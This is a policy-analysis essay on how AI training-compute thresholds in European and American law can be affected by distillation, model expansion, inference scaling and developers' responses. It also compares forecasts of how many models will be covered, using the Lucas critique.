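A developer can also reuse a trained model's parameters. In model expansion, the developer copies them into a larger model, adds new parameters and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved 20 to 76 per cent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. Many of these experiments used models with at most a few hundred million parameters, so the savings may be different near the legal thresholds.

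Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer could train a model below the threshold and then expand it with a second run that is also below the threshold. Both legal systems now count the two runs together if the same company carries out both.

A developer can still benefit from the compute that expansion saves. If training a model from scratch would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations and expansion halves that, the total is 7.5 × 10^25, below the American threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^25, or even 2 × 10^25, for expanded models. A lower threshold seems hard to justify when the law already counts every operation, because the remaining saving is an efficiency gain like any other.

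The Center for Data Innovation mentions two related techniques, pruning and sparse upcycling. In pruning, a developer removes the parameters that contribute least and usually retrains the rest briefly. In sparse upcycling, the developer copies parts of an ordinary model to make the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Both techniques start from existing parameters, so under the European rules the original training compute still counts toward the total.

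If a developer prunes the 3 × 10^26 teacher, the smaller model's total is still at least 3 × 10^26, above both thresholds. If the developer instead trains a student of the same size from fresh parameters on the teacher's answers, the total may be only 2.05 × 10^25. The two models could be equally capable. A developer that wanted to stay below the American threshold would therefore have reason to choose distillation even if pruning were cheaper.

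Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss kickstarting, in which a model learns partly from a teacher but can go on to surpass it. In an experiment with game-playing agents, a kickstarted agent needed only about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch, and it eventually scored 42 per cent higher. The European exclusion for teachers in distillation might also apply to kickstarting, although the guidelines do not mention it.

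### The cost of having a teacher

Distillation can save compute when a teacher model already exists or when one teacher can serve many students. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple tested models of up to about 12 billion parameters and found that, in these cases, distillation beat ordinary training up to a level of compute that rose with the size of the student. When a developer had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was generally the better use of the same total compute.

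A company would therefore lose money by training a teacher only to avoid a compute threshold. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, the teacher in the worked example costs $300 million, while complying with the law costs perhaps one or two million dollars. Companies distil mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run, and some of the student models fall below a threshold as a result.

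A company without its own teacher model has to distill from another developer's. The leading American developers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models, although these terms are hard to enforce and do not apply to models that anyone may download and reuse. In either case, the teacher's developer must first pay for the large training run, and if that run exceeds 10^26 operations, the state laws can apply to that developer before any student model is trained.

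## Moving computation from training to use

A developer can also leave a trained model unchanged and use more computation each time it runs. No law counts the inference compute used to answer customers' questions toward a model's training total, so a model below a threshold might do work that would otherwise take a model above it. Whether this is a practical way around a threshold depends on how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training, and on how often that extra compute is needed.

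### How a fixed model does better

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter. With more tokens, the model can break a problem into parts, check its work and start again after a mistake.

Another method is to have the model attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

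1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 51 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 14 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. A model that averages 5 per cent across a set of problems can gain less from repeated attempts. If it succeeds 10 per cent of the time on half the problems and never on the rest, it will solve at most half the problems however often it tries.

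The developer also needs a way to pick the correct answer from the attempts. If the task is to write code that passes a test, a program can check each attempt. For other tasks, the developer can take the most common answer or have another model judge the attempts. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that choosing among many attempts is a better use of compute than further training if the judge is good and the task is fairly easy, but that the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

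A model can also look things up when answering. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports that searching a collection of training documents and combining several answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Achieving the same improvement through training would have taken at least 11 times more training compute.

Agents combine these methods. An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results. In a team of agents, one copy can split a job among others that work in parallel. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that one task can involve hundreds of calls to the model. Budgets have grown accordingly. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) allowed four agent systems 100 million tokens per task, counting text again each time the model reread it.

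### The exchange rate

In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that each technique could cut training compute about tenfold if inference compute rose by somewhat more than tenfold, or the reverse. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites this and earlier work for a similar estimate that ten times the inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute.

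The research behind these estimates predates reasoning models. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that reasoning was worth about ten times as much pre-training compute on tests of mathematics and science, with a range from 1 to 100. In Anthropic's Claude models, roughly half of the gain came from training the model to reason and half from longer reasoning during use. If a tenfold gain is split evenly, each half is worth about three times as much pre-training compute. The longer reasoning used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, a larger increase than the threefold gain it provided.

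In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by training compute and compared the tokens they used to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Models trained with around 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. Depending on which factor is used, a model with a third of the training compute would need 3.6 to 4.7 times as many tokens. The training totals for most closed models are outside estimates, so even this range is too precise.

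Larger budgets help much more on some tasks than on others. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual and let them submit repeated answers:

| Test | Increase in tokens per run | Average gain (percentage points) |
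|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The TerminalBench figure is weak evidence about the limits of the method, because the budget rose by only about a third and all six models were still improving at the end. The HealthBench result is more informative, since using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they did not. Even the lower figure overstates the gain, because a run received credit for any correct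 answer, including one the model later abandoned.

### Where the trade stops working

According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers can often usefully trade training compute for inference compute over a range of a few factors of ten. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives a more worrying example, in which a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute.

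Ruiloba Portilla doubts that a model could go that far. In every release period, scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every token budget. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adds that if inference compute simply multiplies the effect of training compute, it has the same diminishing returns.

Small models can also gain less from extra reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. But the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder tests, which are presumably closer to the abilities that worry lawmakers.

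But Ruiloba Portilla's data comes mostly from science and mathematics tests and doesn't cover making repeated attempts and selecting among them. On long tasks, the limit seems much further away. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a human expert would take. AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of its cyber tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. It expects that performance in its simulated attacks on computer networks would have kept improving beyond 100 million tokens. A threefold saving in training therefore looks realistic for many tasks, while Ord's thousandfold saving remains speculative.

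### A model at a third of the threshold

Suppose a developer can train either a model slightly above the American threshold or one with a third as much compute. The smaller model uses four times as many tokens to answer a hard question equally well, in line with the GPQA Diamond figures, but each token is cheaper because the model has fewer parameters. Training costs $1 per 10^18 operations, as in the earlier examples. Running a model costs three times as much per operation, because chips work less efficiently when a model generates one token at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

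| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 900 billion | 520 billion |
| Training tokens | 19 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.03 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Training cost | $103 million | $34 million |
| Tokens per hard question | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Operations per question | 1.8 × 10^16 | 4.2 × 10^16 |
| Cost per question | 5.4 cents | 12.5 cents |

The smaller model saves about $68 million in training and costs about 7 cents more per question. The developer saves money overall until customers have asked about 960 million hard questions. A research company that asks 10 million pays an extra $700,000, but a popular service that answers 100 million a day would use up the saving in ten days. At the less favourable rate implied by the Claude models, with 15 times as many tokens, the break-even point falls to about 165 million questions.

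Legal duties barely affect this choice. If training the smaller model also saves $2 million in compliance costs, the break-even point rises by about 28 million questions, or 3 per cent. A developer will mostly choose based on how much use it expects, and the threshold will matter only when the two models' costs are already close.

The costs are very different for a single valuable task. The smaller model could use 100 million tokens on one problem for about $310, which is a low price for finding a serious flaw in widely used software but far too much for drafting an email. Ord suggests that someone might increase inference compute by a factor of 100,000 for a few important tasks and match a much larger model on those tasks alone. Lawmakers concerned with catastrophic misuse have reason to worry about this, because a single success may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

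These costs are also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests falls about 73-fold a year, though another averaging method gives 27-fold. Much of that decline comes from better and smaller models, so the cost of running a given model falls more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

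A developer that plans for heavy inference can also design the training run around it. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fix a training budget of 6 × N × D and an inference budget of 2 × N × k, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and k is the number of attempts. Halving the number of parameters allows twice as many attempts within the same inference budget. They find that the best model is much smaller than the Chinchilla law recommends and is trained on much more data. A compute threshold limits only the training budget, so a developer just below it could use this approach to get more from the training it is allowed. The finding comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters, so applying it near the legal thresholds is an extrapolation.

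### Inference after training and inside it

Ord distinguishes between inference at deployment, when a model uses extra computation to answer a user, and inference during training, when a developer uses inference to produce results that a model then learns from.

When a model uses more compute for inference, its training compute is a weaker guide to what it can do, so some capable systems fall below the threshold. The extra inference also makes those systems more expensive to use. If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute to reach a given level of performance, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. A dangerous ability that depends on extra inference would therefore spread more slowly than one the model acquired in training.

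When a developer uses inference during training, it pays for the long reasoning once, as in distillation, and every later user benefits. This makes the approach much better suited to mass use than paying for long reasoning with every query.

The process can also repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go, used a long search to choose better moves than its network would have chosen alone. The developers then trained the network to predict the search's choices, which made the next search stronger. After many rounds, the network played at a professional level without any search. Ord says it is unclear whether this would work for language models, since it might stall after a few rounds or work only where answers are easy to check. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the conditions for it are now in place, because generating good answers now takes so few resources, but finds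 no direct evidence that developers are doing it.

If a law counts the computation used to generate the answers, inference during training should at least raise a model's total. Ord expects it to push models over the European threshold, but that depends on how many answers are generated. In the example above, ten million long answers from the smaller model take 4.2 × 10^23 operations, about 1 per cent of its training compute. Roughly 1.6 billion answers would bring the total to 10^26. Counting these operations can push a model already near a threshold over it, but a developer whose model is further below could improve it substantially without crossing the threshold.

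### How the laws treat inference

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) classifies twenty ways of governing AI at the time of use. Ansari first reviews existing rules and describes the AI Act, Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary code for frontier AI as "silent" on inference, with no duties attached to it.

This is essentially correct for inference at deployment. It also holds for the American state laws, which Ansari's comparison leaves out. Those laws count compute used for training and later modifications, and running a model for longer doesn't modify it. On European law, Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the phrase "cumulative compute used for training" would have to be stretched considerably to cover the source of a reasoning model's abilities.

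European rules address inference during training. Both Recital 111 of the EU AI Act and the European Commission guidelines count the computation used to generate private synthetic data toward training compute.

The European rule might even count some inference that a company first ran for its customers. If a provider trains a new model on customers' private conversations with an earlier one, the earlier model's answers are synthetic data that the public cannot access. Read literally, the guidelines would add the computation that produced those answers to the new model's total. The provider could object that it used that computation to serve customers, and the guidelines do not settle the point.

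Developers also have an indirect duty under the EU's Code of Practice, which Ord notes requires them to take inference compute into account when they assess a model's risks. This helps with models that are already covered, but not with a smaller model that becomes dangerous only with a large inference budget, unless the Commission designates that model for its capabilities.

### Whether reasoning needs a large training run

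Even if inference compute is useful only to models that have learned to reason, there is only weak evidence that teaching them takes a training run large enough to cross the threshold. Learning to reason added little to the training compute of early models such as o1, and Caparelli Piochi gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10^24 operations of training.

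R1 helps answer this objection because it shows that a developer can teach a model to reason without approaching 10^25 operations. It is less convincing as an example of replacing training with inference, which is how Caparelli Piochi presents it. R1 and o1 both reason at length, so comparing them does not show that R1 made up for less training by reasoning for longer.

The objection is stronger if it concerns the quality of the underlying model. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training do better at every budget. Together, these findings support the defenders' reply to Hooker that the most capable systems will still tend to come from large training runs.

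### Who chooses the budget

Training has one responsible party, or at most a few. Ansari points out that inference separates the roles of the developer, the company that runs the model, the person who uses it, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. A developer might release a model with a modest limit on reasoning, and a customer could call it 10,000 times and keep the best result. If the model's parameters are public, anyone with enough chips can remove the limit. At release, the developer would not know the model's greatest capability, because it depends on how much computation other people later use.

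A threshold for inference compute is hard to design. A limit on each call would be easy to avoid, since a user can divide a large job into many ordinary calls or spread them over several accounts. A limit on each user's total would catch businesses that ask millions of harmless questions. To distinguish these businesses from users splitting up a large job, a provider would have to examine what people ask, which would intrude on their privacy.

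Caparelli Piochi instead proposes duties requiring disclosure and testing. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget available for each call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The testing requirement seems the most valuable, although regulators can learn little from a per-call maximum about an agent that makes hundreds of calls. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a wide range of budgets, which would also show regulators whether a model was still improving when the test stopped.

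Other controls could apply to the companies that run models. Ansari finds that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms use technology that commercial providers already run in production. But the rating assumes that the provider cooperates, and no mechanism is adequate against a state that runs models itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model, and a cloud provider's checks do not apply to someone running a downloaded model on private hardware.

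Ord also suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 operations of pre-training for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy use of inference. The lower threshold would cover R1. But leading models now routinely reason at length, so it would probably become the main threshold. It would still miss a model without such training if someone ran it thousands of times and kept only the answers that passed a test.

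## Forecasts of covered models and what they assumed

A regulator that enforces a compute threshold needs to estimate how many models will exceed it, because its staff must read every notification and risk assessment. In the spring of 2025, researchers published two detailed forecasts. Both extend trends from years when hardly any developer had a legal reason to consider how much compute a model used. If developers now shrink their training runs, distil larger models or move computation to where the law doesn't count it, fewer models will exceed the thresholds than forecast.

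### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described this kind of error in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), and his argument is now called the Lucas critique. Governments at the time used statistical models of the economy to predict the effects of new policies. Economists estimated the relations in these models from past data and kept them fixed when they changed the policy in the model. Lucas argued that the relations came from people's decisions, which depended partly on the policies people expected. A new policy changes those decisions, so the old relations may no longer hold.

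Inflation was one of his examples. In older data, high inflation tended to go with low unemployment, partly because businesses mistook a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own goods. A government that noticed the pattern might try to keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. But once businesses expected high inflation, they would stop making the mistake, and the gain in employment would disappear.

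For compute thresholds, the past relation is the number of models of each size. Let N(x) be the number of models that developers would train with more than x operations if no law mentioned compute. The simplest forecast for a threshold T is N(T), which is correct only if nobody changes a training run because of T. In the earlier model of a notch, developers whose preferred run is between T and rT shrink it to T, and everyone else carries on as before. The forecast should then be

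covered models = N(rT)

Because the ratio r rises with the cost of compliance, a forecast of covered models has to include a rule for how developers choose their compute once the threshold exists. Leaving out the rule amounts to assuming that r is 1. That assumption may be nearly right, since the critique doesn't show that any error is large.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed various thresholds by the end of each year through 2028. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, where models qualify by being highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, historically important or the best on some test. They fitted their trends to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because its data were still incomplete.

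Kumar and Manning first projected the world's total computation for AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while Romeo Dean forecast that all AI computation would grow 3.4-fold a year. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, for a combined rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest went to running models, experiments and other uses.

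The next step divides the training compute among models. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest model takes between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute. For the others they rely on a regularity in the data. If m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the largest model's, the share of all training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is roughly

share = m^k

where k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90 per cent of the compute, and models in the next tenfold band get 9 per cent. Models in the lower band are also ten times smaller, so the two bands contain about the same number of models. Kumar and Manning filled each band with randomly drawn models until its compute ran out, and repeated the whole calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

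The largest model's share of the year's compute strongly affects the result. In one of their examples, each band contains about 56 models if that share is 5 per cent, but only about five if it is 50 per cent.

The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 operations (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Kumar and Manning also counted the models within a factor of ten of the largest one trained so far. They again assumed that developers would not respond to a threshold defined this way, and the number stays at 14 to 16 new models a year.

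Kumar and Manning write that the rules could make it less attractive to release covered models, in which case their counts would be too high, but they do not model this response. It would matter most in Europe, where the duties depend on placing a model on the market. Kumar and Manning do not discuss developers who train a smaller model instead. They add that they might also overcount because some models will be available only in countries such as China, and because the AI Act may not apply to image and video generators or to models already on the market in August 2025.

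They also say they might undercount because the law could cover companies that modify other developers' models, such as a company that adds software around a model before selling an application. The forecast came out three months before the European Commission's guidelines set the one-third test for modified models. Adding software uses no training compute, so this correction now looks small. A more lasting source of undercounting is the database, which leaves out many less prominent models. This undercount should grow as the largest models move further above a threshold.

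### Epoch AI's projection

The second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), appeared a month later and starts from the largest training run instead of the world's total computation. To estimate that run's compute, Epoch AI multiplied the money invested in its hardware by the operations per second that a dollar buys and by the length of the run. In the median scenario, investment grows about threefold a year, reaching $200 billion by 2030. Because computing also gets cheaper and runs get slightly longer, the compute of the largest run grows about 4.6-fold a year.

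Epoch AI then projected that the number of new notable models would grow by 18 per cent a year to 162 in 2030, including 11 within a factor of ten of the largest run. It assumed the rest would follow the distribution of sizes from 2010 to 2024, reshaped to fit the number expected near the top. Finally, it drew models from this distribution and counted those above each threshold.

The table compares the medians, with Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent intervals in brackets. Epoch AI gives its figures for the start of a year, so the table lists them under the end of the previous year.

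| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | not given |
| 2029 | not given | not given | 235 |

Epoch AI also worked out two more extreme scenarios. In the conservative one, investment levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come near the largest run, which gives about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. In the aggressive one, investment reaches $1 trillion, and the counts for those dates are about 80 and 528.

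Epoch AI treats a base model and later versions built on it as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. Regulators will therefore face more versions than the projected number of models, though the European guidelines also don't treat a provider's later training of its own model as creating a new one.

Epoch AI addresses developers' response in only one sentence, noting that its projection does not account for the effect of regulation on the number of models above a threshold, and it does not estimate that effect. The projection also leaves out algorithmic progress as a separate input, because there was little evidence on how more efficient methods affect investment.

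Both groups tested their methods on past data. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but important inputs to their forecasts came from those same years, and some of the intervals are wide. For models above 10^23 operations in 2023, the interval runs from 36 to 128, and the actual number was 54. Epoch AI's test was harder because it used only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of five models across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models.

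These tests provide some evidence that the trends are stable, but the Lucas critique concerns what happens after the policy changes. The European and Californian duties began only after 2024, and Biden's threshold was above every model known at the time, so no backtest on data up to 2024 could have detected a response. The two forecasts for 2026 are similar, but this is also weak confirmation because both used the same database.

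### The Commerce Department's estimate

The US Department of Commerce estimated in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds in Biden's order. It expected the number to rise over the next few years as the technology advanced, but gave no figure for any later date.

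The department's notice does not mention that companies might stay below the threshold. It does note that the government's later changes to the technical conditions might limit the number of additional companies. This level of detail was reasonable because the department needed to establish that the rule would not burden small businesses, which was true whether five or 15 large technology companies had to report.

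A compute threshold should also affect a count of companies less than a count of models, because the proposed rule gave a company little to gain from shrinking a single model. Any company that acquired a large enough computing cluster would also have had to report, however small it kept each training run. A company that had reported and then dropped below both thresholds would still have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

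### An illustrative correction

A rough correction for developers' response needs an estimate of how many models would lie just above a threshold. Kumar and Manning's medians for 2028 provide two points, 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. A power law through them has an exponent of log(165/81)/log(10), or about 0.31. Continued above the American threshold, it gives

N(x) = 81 × (x/10^26)^−0.31

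If compliance costs about $5 million, shrinking a $100 million run to stay below the threshold T is worthwhile for developers whose preferred run is between T and 1.4T. If they all do so, N(1.4T) models remain covered, or about 73. If compliance costs about $20 million, the range extends to 2T and about 65 models remain. The Future Society's much lower cost estimate implied a range up to only about 1.2T, which would leave 77.

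The same formula can represent a change in technology. If every model needs a tenth of the compute, only models that would have used more than 10^27 operations still exceed 10^26, and the count falls to about 40.

The power law probably understates the effect. Kumar and Manning's median number of models above 10^27 is 27, whereas the formula gives 40, so the tail gets steeper towards the largest models. A second power law, through 81 and 27, has an exponent of 0.48. All the results in the table are illustrative:

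| Change | Models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, exponent 0.31 | Same, exponent 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 81 |
| All developers up to 1.4T shrink their runs | 73 | 69 |
| All developers up to 2T shrink their runs | 65 | 58 |
| Every model needs ten times less compute | 40 | 27 |

A steeper tail enlarges the effect because a larger share of covered models is just above the threshold. If the tail has exponent a, the share of covered models between the threshold T and rT is 1 − r^−a. For r = 1.4, the share is 10 per cent when the exponent is 0.31, 15 per cent when it is 0.48 and 29 per cent when it is 1.

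The number of models falls most steeply with compute when the threshold is close to the largest models. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026 are 24 models above 10^26 and two above 10^27. A power law through those points has an exponent of about 1.1. Under that power law, the 24 models would fall to 17 if every developer planning a run of up to 1.4 times the 10^26 threshold shrank it to stay below the threshold, and to 11 if every developer planning a run of up to twice the threshold did so. If the models between 10^26 and 10^27 were instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the counts would be 21 and 17. Under both assumptions, shrinking these runs removes a larger share of models in 2026 than in 2028.

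Actual models also cluster near the European threshold. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, includes 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and gives numerical estimates for 25 of them. Six of the 25 (24 per cent) used no more than 1.4 times the threshold, and nine (36 per cent) used no more than twice the threshold. An exponent of 0.31 implies much lower shares, of 10 and 19 per cent. The list predates the European duties, so it shows roughly how many developers might have had a reason to shrink their training runs, but not how many did.

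The correction seems to overstate the response in two ways. It assumes that every developer in the range shrinks its run, although companies that already have a covered model have much less reason to. It also applies the response to all 81 models, although about seven of them should have come out before California's law took effect. But if developers could easily replace counted computation with uncounted computation, the response would extend to larger runs.

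Correcting for developers avoiding the threshold would change the forecast less than its other uncertainties do. Kumar and Manning repeated their calculation with different assumptions about growth, the largest model's share of compute and the division of compute among models. Changing one assumption at a time gave medians from 64 to 113 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028. Errors in these assumptions could raise or lower the count, but avoidance always lowers it, so averaging more forecasts that ignore avoidance would not remove the bias.

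### The forecasts against later counts

Epoch AI's list has 33 models above the European threshold of 10^25, close to Kumar and Manning's forecast. Their medians rise from 23 such models at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, which implies about 34 in the middle of 2025. The match tests only a few months of the forecast, because about 30 such models already existed when Kumar and Manning published in April. Epoch AI also names 22 other models that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

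Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was seven models above the threshold. Eight models on the list have no numerical estimate, and some of those may also have exceeded it.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the largest training runs have grown more slowly than forecast. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the largest run should have reached about 2 × 10^27 operations a year after Grok 3. An Epoch AI summary from mid-2026 or later still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is two models above 10^27, though their interval includes zero. Larger runs may exist, since most leading developers keep their compute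 totals secret.

Outside estimates may also have been too high. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this total includes post-training. Another participant in the discussion had estimated that pre-training Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and responded to the disclosure by working through the case for a quarter of that.

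No complete count for the end of 2026 is available, but the forecasts of 24 and about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP look too high. A law firm's mid-2026 summary of the Illinois act referred to only a handful.

The way outsiders count models also makes avoidance hard to see. When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method relies on the assumption that models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute. If a developer distills a larger model and matches the scores of models above the threshold with a training run below it, the method will tend to place the new model above the threshold. A count built this way could therefore match a forecast even if many developers had stayed below the threshold to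 avoid the law.

### Response or changed technology

A shortfall at the end of 2026 would not by itself confirm the Lucas critique. Developers might train fewer models above a threshold in response to the law, or because they found better uses for their compute than larger training runs. In the last row of the correction table, the count falls to 40 if every model needs ten times less compute, but it would also fall to 40 if developers got every model between T and 10T below the threshold.

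If companies shrink training runs to avoid the law, runs should bunch just below the threshold, which better training methods would not cause. The shrinking should begin around the time the legal duties do, or slightly earlier as companies prepare, and it should occur mainly at companies without a covered model. Better methods would affect runs of every size, including those at companies that already have duties.

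The available evidence from 2026 fits a change in technology better than an effort to avoid the law. The largest known training run is about five times the American threshold, so its developer gained no exemption by not making it larger. Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to better algorithms, and it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which would cover more of its own models. A company keeping its runs small to avoid the law would be unlikely to propose that.

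The rate of progress also changed. OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 of its models after pre-training, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that the error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Better methods and larger training runs both lower the error, so the cause can't be determined from the error alone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows a similar decline for Anthropic's models. Most of Anthropic's models that year took less than 10^26 operations, so better methods probably explain a good part of the decline.

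Both forecasts extend trends that already include steady efficiency gains, which developers mostly used to train better models. A forecast goes wrong when efficiency improves at a different rate, or when developers start using the gains differently, for example by spending more on reinforcement learning experiments or on running their models.

Epoch AI points out that faster algorithmic progress might also put more models above the threshold, by making the next generation of models more valuable and so increasing investment. But if capabilities stopped improving at some level of compute, faster progress would bring developers to that point sooner and investment would probably slow.

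The Lucas critique concerns changes that a policy itself causes, so it doesn't apply to a forecast that gets the technology wrong. If the law covers fewer models than forecast because developers are moving computation to where it isn't counted, a regulator could cover more of them by closing gaps in the counting rules. Closing those gaps will add few models if the shortfall is due to better methods.

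The critique applies only weakly to models far above a threshold, because their developers would lose much more from a smaller training run than they would save in compliance costs. More models will fall into this group as training runs grow, so the effect of simply shrinking runs to stay under a fixed threshold should fade. The practical advice in both forecasts is that regulators should prepare for many more models or adjust the threshold. The critique does little to weaken this advice, since an office without enough staff to supervise 81 models would not have enough to supervise 73 either.

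Neither forecast includes the cost of compliance, so each gives the same number of covered models whether the law requires a short transparency report or a yearly audit with the power to block release. This omission matters more when a legislature uses a forecast to decide how demanding the duties should be. In the illustrative correction, raising compliance costs for a $100 million run from about $1.4 million to $20 million would reduce the 2028 count from 77 to 65, with no change in the technology.

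## What developers have done under the thresholds

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish said these included some frontier models, meaning models among the most capable available, and credited better algorithms. The statement is unusually direct evidence of how a leading developer trains under California's SB 53. If it is accurate, the American threshold misses some of the models that lawmakers most wanted to cover. The disclosure leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge whether Anthropic was avoiding the law.

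### What the disclosure leaves out

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models. A total of 9.5 × 10^25 operations would suggest that the developer cut the run to fit under the 10^26 threshold, whereas 3 × 10^25 would suggest that the threshold didn't influence the size of the run.

McCandlish did not explain how Anthropic counts compute either. The totals include post-training, but outsiders do not know how the company treats compute used for synthetic data, reward models and running teacher models. Counting any of these could push a model that is near the threshold over it.

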